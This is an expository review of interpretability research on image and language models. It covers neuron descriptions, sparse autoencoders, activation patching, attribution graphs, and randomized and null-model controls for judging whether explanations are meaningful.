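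Late layers therefore share more than the early examples suggest. But these dimensions describe similarities between photographs and may not correspond to units or circuits. The less universal dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarities as the universal ones, so a large part of what a late layer represents is specific to one model and hard for people to name.

Circuits for whole categories vary widely too. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed connections from a network while trying to preserve its output for one category. Keeping 5% of the connections typically retained 85% of the original performance on the study's measure. But performance typically peaked at 188% of the original with 13% of the connections, so the reduced circuit was doing something the full network did not. In the same network, some pairs of categories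 shared less than 1% of their circuits and others more than 99%.

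## Methods and ideas taken over by language-model research

In 2021 the researchers who had studied circuits in InceptionV1 turned to language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces this move. Chris Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps, which more and more researchers distrusted. When members of the group left OpenAI for Anthropic, they took the term and the approach with them.

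Language researchers were already borrowing saliency methods from computer vision around 2016. But some of their methods resemble the image work without having come from it, so a claim of influence should rest on stronger evidence, such as a citation or a shared author.

### Top-activating sentences and the BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They expected the sentences that most activate a neuron to show what it detects, and cited Network Dissection and *Zoom In* as examples of how productive this idea had been for images.

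They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations of the last layer at a special marker that opens the input, a common way to summarize a whole sentence. They then read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a neuron. Neuron 221 gave these results:

| Collection | Sentences that most activate neuron 221 |
|---|---|
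| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Each list seems to show a clear pattern until one compares it with the next. To find out how common this is, researchers asked pairs of annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them how the sets had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions, and only 14% of the 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random directions also produced apparent patterns in images, and Bau and colleagues had needed labels for a whole dataset to show that units matched concepts better than random directions did.

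Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentence furthest in any direction therefore has similar neighbors that also lie far out. What these sentences have in common may not be what the direction means, just as "north" doesn't mean Norwegian or Tunisian, even though the northernmost people in mainland Europe are Norwegians and the northernmost in Africa are Tunisians.

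Some directions have a meaning that holds across collections. The researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this pattern would appear for 2/5!, or 1.7%, of neuron-word pairs in one collection, and practically never in all four. It appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs in a single collection and for 1.9% in all four. Reading only the ten sentences with the highest activation is a poor way to find such trends, because a sentence about a song, for example, also contains many other things.

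The study is small and mainly covers the last layer of one model. The airplane unit in VGG-16 still detected airplanes in photographs from another dataset, so a description can hold across datasets. But testing a description on a second dataset takes little work, and an interpretation based on only one has not passed that test.

### Descriptions written by a language model

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons of the kind researchers usually inspect, too many for people to read through. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a newer model, to describe them. The work is connected to image circuits through Nick Cammarata, who had the idea, and Gabriel Goh, both of whom had worked on the curve detectors.

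First, GPT-4 receives text excerpts as lists of tokens (words or parts of words), each followed by the neuron's activation, and writes a short description of the neuron. Then GPT-4 uses only the description and some text to predict the activation at each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Borowski and colleagues had also judged explanations by whether they help to predict activations, but had people make the predictions instead of GPT-4. The contribution list in the GPT-4 study credits the scoring method to William Saunders and does not mention the Borowski group's experiments with photographs, so the two groups may have arrived at the idea independently.

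More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI conceded in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that the descriptions do not cover a neuron's effects. For example, a neuron that is active at periods might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they collected sentences with words that fit the description and sentences with words that activated the neuron. On average, only 64% of the words that fit the description activated the neuron, and half of the words that activated it fit the description. (They call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage for object detectors, because they treat the description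 as the detector.) One neuron "for days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

How can a description score above 0.8 and be wrong so often? The score comes from only ten pieces of text, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only for "2000", with the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share *p* of all texts does, the probability is

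$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

which is 0.5% when *p* is 0.1%. Object detectors had looked good for a similar reason when researchers judged them by their top 60 images.

The audit also tested whether neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions affect the model's answers. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model answers 2001. The researchers took a neuron's activation from this prompt and inserted it while the model processed "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They repeated this with increasingly large groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did far better, so the layers did contain relevant neurons that selection by description had missed. No single neuron changed an answer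 in any of the tasks, which may reflect redundancy among neurons as much as bad descriptions.

Automatic description of features became standard partly because it got cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, puts the cost of describing 1.5 million features at $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that the descriptions often score similarly for trained models and models with random weights, so the scores remain a weak guide to quality.

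### Synthesizing an input for a neuron

Activation maximization needs to change its input in tiny steps, which it cannot do with text because words are discrete. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) modeled their method on feature visualization and got around this problem by allowing inputs that are not actual words. BERT receives each word as a list of 30,522 numbers, one for every entry in its vocabulary, with a 1 for that word and 0 everywhere else. They let gradient ascent change these numbers freely, so the input could become, say, 0.7 of one word minus 0.2 of another.

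They did this for 924 neurons, using one-word inputs. The synthesized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron. But the synthesized inputs didn't resemble any real word. Their similarity to the nearest word averaged 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. On this scale, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, while "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For one neuron in the last layer, the nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting".

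Baeumel and colleagues conclude that describing a neuron in terms of words misses what it encodes, because words produce only about 3% of the activation it can reach. This doesn't follow, because BERT never receives the inputs that produce the higher activations when it processes text. Those inputs may reveal little about how it does so, just as colored static reveals little about how an image network recognizes photographs. Image researchers had added penalties, jitter and generators for this reason, but this experiment used none of them. An earlier attempt, by Poerner and others in 2018, did the opposite and required the input to consist of real words.

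Maximizing 250 to 450 BERT neurons together produced inputs close to words. This is less surprising given that the researchers had picked each group for its strong response to a particular word, but it still suggests that BERT represents a word across hundreds of neurons.

### From neurons to dictionaries of directions

Polysemantic units in image networks gave researchers one reason to suspect superposition, which led them to look for directions instead of neurons. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding those directions, to decades of research on sparse coding that began well before AlexNet.

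After successes on small models in 2023, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The team included Olah and Shan Carter, who had both co-written *Zoom In*, and Adam Pearce, who had helped uncover the BERT illusion.

The largest dictionary had about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Raising the activation of such a direction steered the model's output toward its subject.

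Templeton and colleagues reported that 65% of the directions in their largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. They had chosen their main examples for being easy to interpret, and they admitted that they had no rigorous way to check whether the directions capture what the model computes. *EIS XIII*, a critical review from the same month, criticized "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept" and called for tests against competing methods.

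Such tests came in 2025, and the results were disappointing. Most used probes, which are simple classifiers that read some property of a text from a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two toolkits on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had run on a front page. One toolkit contained five ordinary kinds of probe, and the other contained those plus probes that use a few directions from an autoencoder. For each task, they picked each toolkit's best probe on one set of examples and scored it on another.

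With plenty of data, an autoencoder probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes to the options slightly lowered the average score. This can happen when a probe does well by luck on the set used for selection and then does worse on the set used for scoring. Adding them also brought no average gain when there were few examples or one answer was much rarer than the other. In direct comparisons with noisy labels or altered test texts, the autoencoder probes tended to do worse than an ordinary one.

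Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025. They wanted to detect prompts with harmful intent, including prompts disguised by tricks absent from the training data. With these new tricks, an ordinary linear probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. A probe on the autoencoder's single best direction could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about 20 directions could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new tricks. Part of the loss came from the autoencoder itself, since a probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored about 4 to 5 percentage points lower on the new tricks than one trained on the original activations.

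The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it did find one good use for them, which was exposing a flaw in the data. A direction that responded to question marks also separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones. But Kantamneni and colleagues had already found such flaws with ordinary probes.

The researcher Sam Marks disputed the meaning of the DeepMind results in a public exchange, arguing that even a perfect list of a model's concepts would not guarantee that a classifier using a few of them would perform better on new data. He thinks a fairer test is to have people inspect the directions and remove the ones a classifier should not use. He and his colleagues had earlier used this method to remove gender from a classifier without any examples that isolated gender. He concedes that deleting gendered words also works well for that task.

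*Position* (2025) also defends autoencoders by arguing that the failures concern concepts the researcher already has in mind, for which a probe trained on labeled examples has an obvious advantage. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. The DeepMind team largely agrees that discovery is the most promising use of autoencoders. Marks disagrees and attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovery.

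Steering has done little better in comparisons. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to steer models toward simple subjects such as coffee or yoga. Methods that translate activations directly into vocabulary words beat autoencoders, and editing activations often made the text less coherent than asking for the subject in the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites a comparison of methods for steering the language of a model's answers. A direction computed from the raw activations scored 84.5, and autoencoder directions scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain some of the gap.

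The image results had looked more favorable. Gorton found previously overlooked curve detectors, and Kim and colleagues found learned directions easier to interpret than neurons. Neither study tested whether the directions beat a simpler method at a practical task.

### From ablation to patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, as Huang and colleagues did with the years. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first uses on neural networks to two groups in 2020, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, both of which studied language. The underlying idea comes from research on causation. Patching resembles a refinement of the ablation experiments on image networks, since it uses a value that the model produces instead of an arbitrary zero, but those experiments are not its documented origin.

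In these experiments, as in ablation, the network may compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later component adds 2 points more than before. The score falls by only 1, so the component looks a third as important as it was.

Patching can also make a component look important when the model does not use it. Aleksandar Makelov and others showed in 2024 how this happens when researchers patch a direction instead of a neuron. Two activations are enough to see it. The first is 1 for French cities and −1 for all others, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but a later layer would answer "France" if it rose. Patching from Paris (1, 0) into Rome (−1, 0) gives:

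| What the researcher patches | First activation | Second activation | Answer for Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | Italy |
| The first activation | 1 | 0 | Italy |
| The second activation | −1 | 0 | Italy |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | France |

Paris and Rome differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding that part to Rome gives (0, 1), which makes the second activation nonzero. The answer changes as predicted, but through a route the model never normally uses, and the real calculation may happen elsewhere. A successful edit therefore shows what the edit can do, but a claim about the model's normal calculation needs more evidence. Patching the two parts separately, as in the table, would reveal the problem in this case.

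Autoencoders add a difficulty of their own. If *h* is the original list of activations and $\hat h$ the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, a researcher who edits a feature and inserts the new reconstruction $\hat h'$ also deletes everything that the autoencoder had missed. The remedy is to add only the change:

$$h'=h+(\hat h'-\hat h)$$

This isolates the effect of the edit, but it can produce a combination of activations that no real text would, just as blacking out part of a photograph can produce an image unlike real photographs.

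### From image circuits to attribution graphs

A weight in InceptionV1 connects two units in the same way for every photograph, so Olah and colleagues could look for circuits in the weights alone. Modern language models also have attention heads, components whose connections depend on the input because they compute, for each new text, which earlier tokens to take information from.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic described the best-known early circuit in a language model and called its main parts induction heads. When a text runs "A B A B A", the circuit finds an earlier "A", attends to the token after it and predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that even this circuit covers only part of the path from input to answer.

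Larger models proved harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe DeepMind's 2023 attempt to interpret Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. After months of work, the researchers identified components involved in one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and others at Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate much of this work. The researchers train transcoders to replace part of the model, substituting learned features for neurons. For a single prompt, a graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. This method clearly descends from the work on image circuits, since Ameisen had worked with Olah and Carter on *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

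The paper that introduced these graphs lists several limitations. A graph does not explain why an attention head attends to one token rather than another. The transcoders reproduce the activations imperfectly, and the remainder appears in the graph as uninterpreted error. The replacement model built from the transcoders may also reach the original model's answer by different steps. A graph describes only one prompt, whereas the weights of the curve circuit apply to every image.

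In the exchange with Marks, another researcher praised this work for giving up the hope that the learned features are the model's "true basis" and accepting that people may need to adjust them by hand. This position is more modest than the first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are the fundamental units of a network.

### A cycle or a record of progress

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two communities within what outsiders see as one field. The older community, in natural language processing, had analyzed neurons, attention and internal representations since about 2016 and had held its own workshop since 2018. The newer one came from computer vision or from outside machine learning, and many of its members worried about catastrophic risks from AI. They published mostly on blogs and forums until mid-2023. Members of the older community complained that the newcomers kept reinventing its methods.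 For example, a popular guide traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, although the method was first used in 2020.

The newcomers even came back to what they had left: by 2023 they were using gradient-based attribution again.

Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize the field for repeatedly getting excited about findings that later disappointed. They list feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT neurons, the Chinchilla circuit and sparse autoencoders as examples, and write that "none have stood the test of time". They think the field's aim is mistaken, because the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop.

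"The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" oversimplifies the history. It says that saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomized a network's layers, but Adebayo and colleagues found this only for some methods, and the plain gradient passed their test. Its list of earlier work also omits curve detectors, which survived an outside check. The alternative it proposes relies on directions in activation space, much as sparse autoencoders do. Its case is stronger on practical usefulness, because Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had made nearly the same complaint about their own work two months earlier. They wrote that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where autoencoders beat simple methods.

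People who see cumulative progress can point out that the refuting was done by researchers who had worked on these approaches themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues had been looking for meaningful neurons, and the DeepMind team had trained and released the autoencoders that it later found inadequate. Smith and colleagues also mention a newer type of autoencoder that reduces some known faults, and say that fundamental flaws are very hard to distinguish from fixable ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses the 113-task study, likewise says that a future version may prove useful even if current ones do not.

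Barez and colleagues place image networks, linguistics and neuroscience in a single history, but distinguish direct influence from resemblance. They write that autoencoders build directly on sparse coding, while the circuits found in language models only "resonate" with attempts in the 1990s to extract simple machines from recurrent networks. Disputes over whether attention explains a model's answer likewise resemble the earlier ones over saliency maps. Saphra co-wrote the survey with researchers from both communities.

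## Randomized controls in language-model interpretability

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by checking whether the maps looked the same after the network's weights were randomized. Researchers now run similar controls on interpretability methods for language models. Some controls randomize the labels, some the model's weights, and some a part of the explanation method itself. These controls test different things, and much of the disagreement over the results comes from treating them as the same test.

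### Random labels for probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations. If it accurately predicts each word's part of speech, the activations may represent parts of speech. But the activations may only identify the word, and the probe may have memorized that "the" is an article and "Paris" is a proper noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize. For every distinct word, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Run" might count as a preposition throughout, whether it is a noun or a verb in the sentence. A language model has no way of learning such tags, so the probe has to identify the word and memorize its tag. They called this a control task and compared the two accuracies:

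$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real tags}-\text{accuracy on random tags}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but their selectivity, the difference between real-tag and random-tag accuracy, was 26.0 and 4.5 points. The larger probe could therefore have reached most of its accuracy by memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

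Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Source of the activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on top of ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained layer. But words are harder to identify from the second layer's activations, so Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe must have relied on something the model had learned.

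The same table shows a weakness of the method. Accuracy on random tags varies by ten points with the same probe, so it depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe got 74.48% of random tags right, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this result to the assumption that activations cannot contain information about random tags. Activations that identify the word do contain this information, because the word determines the tag. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring how compactly one can describe the labels given the activations, which they say avoids tuning the probe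 for selectivity.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On one task in *Refit the Probe* (2026), real probes scored at least 99.97%, while control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

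### Autoencoders on untrained transformers

Thomas Heap and colleagues ran the closest equivalent of the original randomization test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights from the Pythia family, and on several altered versions of the same models:

- The model as it was before training.
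- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the input and output.
- The trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurs, so that "dog" never looks the same twice.

A language model then described 100 directions from each autoencoder. It scored each description by judging, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the direction. For the largest model tested, the scores for the trained version and the versions with random weights overlapped. Only the version with noisy embeddings scored near chance. The random models were also closer than the noisy one to the trained model in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder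 reproduces. The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random versions was wider for small models, which fits an earlier result in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

Random weights do not make a model random in every respect. Suppose a token's embedding is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a sparse list of features and the columns of *D* are their directions. A random matrix *W* turns it into

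$$Wx=(WD)z$$

This is the same sparse list with new directions, which an autoencoder may well find. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with such steps preserved the sparse structure and perhaps strengthened it. They did not determine which effect explains the results for Pythia.

The directions in the random models were simple. One direction in a model with random weights was described as "Adjectives describing size", along with some further guesses, but the word "small" activated it in all three of the top examples printed. Such a description can easily score well because "small" is an adjective describing size.

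Heap and colleagues found a measure that picks up the difference. For each direction, let $p_t$ be the share of its activation on the top examples that falls on token *t*. The entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

is 0 if a single token accounts for all the activation, and 3 if eight tokens contribute equally. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. High entropy alone proves nothing, because the version with noisy embeddings had the highest of all. The telling cases are directions that respond to many different tokens and still have an accurate description. These appeared in the trained 6.9-billion-weight model, while in its random versions, the scores fell as entropy rose.

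Some researchers accepted the result but blamed part of it on how the pipeline writes and scores descriptions, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The commenter was not surprised by the rest and thinks autoencoders learn features of the data rather than of the model.

### Three thousand features with a known answer

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether autoencoders find the right features in cases where those features are already known. They then randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model.

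They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 activations and made each data point by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. To make recovery easier, they matched the autoencoders' settings to the data, with 3,200 directions to learn and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted an original direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

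The experiment compared four designs, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active directions. TopK keeps the 20 highest activations for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so one input can have more active directions than another. JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and Matryoshka organizes its dictionary as a hierarchy.

| | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by the other three |
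|---|---|---|---|
| All features equally common | About 67% for the other three | 99.9% | Almost none (BatchTopK: 3 of 3,200) |
| Some features far rarer than others | About 71% for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

In the more realistic second row, the most common features appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. The most common 9% of these features account for roughly 59% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing nearly all the rare ones. The first row's result is more surprising because all features were equally common. With 3,200 directions in a space of only 100 dimensions, there are evidently many ways to approximate a data point without using the directions that produced it.

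TopK's success shows that the equal-frequency task was solvable. Korznikov and colleagues think its strict limit on the number of active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also recovered features best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. But it showed no such advantage on real activations, since there too, partly random versions of TopK came close to the trained one.

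### Dictionaries with frozen parts

For the experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues mostly used the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each autoencoder had 73,728 directions. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three versions in which some part stayed random:

- A frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Training adjusts only when each direction is active and how strongly.
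- A frozen encoder has random activation patterns. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.
- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions that can move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

The abstract reports that these baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These numbers come from different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK show that no single one matches the trained autoencoder on everything:

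| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Probing with one direction | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The interpretability score also seems to come from the soft-frozen decoder, for which the text gives 0.88.

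The soft-frozen decoder is a much weaker control than the frozen one because it can learn a great deal. Gemma's activations at this layer have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even the closest of 73,728 random directions would usually have only about 0.1 with a given feature. Now let a direction move as far as the rule allows, from its random start *r* toward an unrelated feature *f*:

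$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,f$$

The direction's similarity to the feature is now 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of pointing straight at an arbitrary feature, but it can still contain a large share of one.

Their additional experiment supports this reading. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and freezing the directions entirely lowered it to about 0.56. Much of the result therefore depends on the small movements that the limit still allows. They included the soft-frozen version because an ordinary autoencoder's directions had hardly moved after a tenth of its training, when explained variance had already reached 0.82, close to its final value of 0.86. The soft-frozen decoder is a fair test of whether small movements are enough for good scores, but because its directions can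 still move, it cannot properly test whether an autoencoder can get those scores without learning any directions.

Interpretability and probing scores both depend on when a direction is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder control still trains the encoder, so the relevant control for these scores is the frozen encoder. Its probing score was 0.638, where guessing gives 0.5. Only about 30% of its directions had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averaged 0.90. That is a clear difference, though it is surprising that random activation patterns produce so many describable directions.

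The editing scores need a baseline too. In this test, a researcher transfers values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the model should then place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first half and pass the second. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore not far above the score for doing nothing. In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so it means little that the frozen ones came close.

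With three training runs per version, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" them. The experiments do establish that a good score reported without a baseline is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They ask anyone who proposes a new design to train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap for each score.

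### Would a second run find the same features?

In 2025 Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same model and data, but with different random initial weights, often learned substantially different features. Their dictionaries should have been similar if they listed the model's real features.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work that makes this less alarming. The features span similar spaces even when they differ individually. For example, two dictionaries may divide the same circle of curve orientations at different angles. The unstable features also contribute little to the reconstruction.

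Ghosh and colleagues tested how the amount of training data affects the match by training autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and pairing each one's features with those of a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that met a strict matching standard rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. The usual scores did not reflect this increase. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, probing results hardly changed, and automatic interpretability scores sometimes got worse with more data.

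They also proved that features from smaller and larger samples converge as the data grows, under certain conditions. One is that training finds a best solution. Another is that all the best solutions contain the same features, and nobody knows whether this is true for real language models. If it isn't, the two sets of features may never converge, even with more data.

A feature can also be unstable within a single autoencoder. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features of TopK autoencoders stay active when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Raising the number of features allowed per token from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction, but the chance that a rare feature stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Rare features are often selected by a small margin, so a slight change in wording can deactivate them. Some may respond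 to the wording itself, and those should turn off when it changes.

Reproducibility is necessary for some claims, but like a good interpretability score, it doesn't show that the model learned a feature in training. A direction for the word "small" would probably appear repeatedly even in a model with random weights.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some brain regions appeared to be related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 regions are inactive and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will appear to respond.

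In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue that the field has a more serious form of the same problem, because probes, saliency maps, autoencoders and circuit searches can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would then report the uncertainty and compare the result with a null model, a network that lacks the thing they want to explain.

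This framework separates two problems that people often lump together as "fragility". Estimation error is variation from limited data, random starting points or uncorrected multiple tests, and it can be reduced with more data and better statistics. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well, and collecting more of the same kind of data cannot show which is right.

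One example of non-identifiability is a network whose input *X* is 0 or 1. Two units, *A* and *B*, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests a proposed circuit by setting every unit outside it to zero.

| | Output for *X* = 0 | Output for *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, *A* forced to 1 | *X* = 0, *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with *A* only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
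| Circuit with *B* only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because *A* and *B* are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 singles out the circuit with both units, the only one that still agrees with the network. The researcher knew which interventions to try in this case, but Méloux and colleagues concede that finding them in a large network is an open problem.

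### A null-model test, step by step

Suppose the claim is that a layer of BERT represents whether a film review is positive.

1. Choose a statistic that measures how well the explanation works. Here it is the accuracy of a linear probe on sentences it was not trained on.
2. Choose a null model. Giving BERT entirely new random weights keeps its architecture and removes everything it learned.
3. Train and test the probe on the real model, and call its accuracy $T_{\text{obs}}$.
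4. Repeat the whole procedure, including the training of the probe, on *B* different random models.
5. Count how many of them do at least as well as the real one, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{T_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

6. Report the size of the gap as well as *p*.

With 100 random models, *p* is 1/101 (about 0.01) if none reaches the real model's accuracy, and 5/101 (just under 0.05) if four do.

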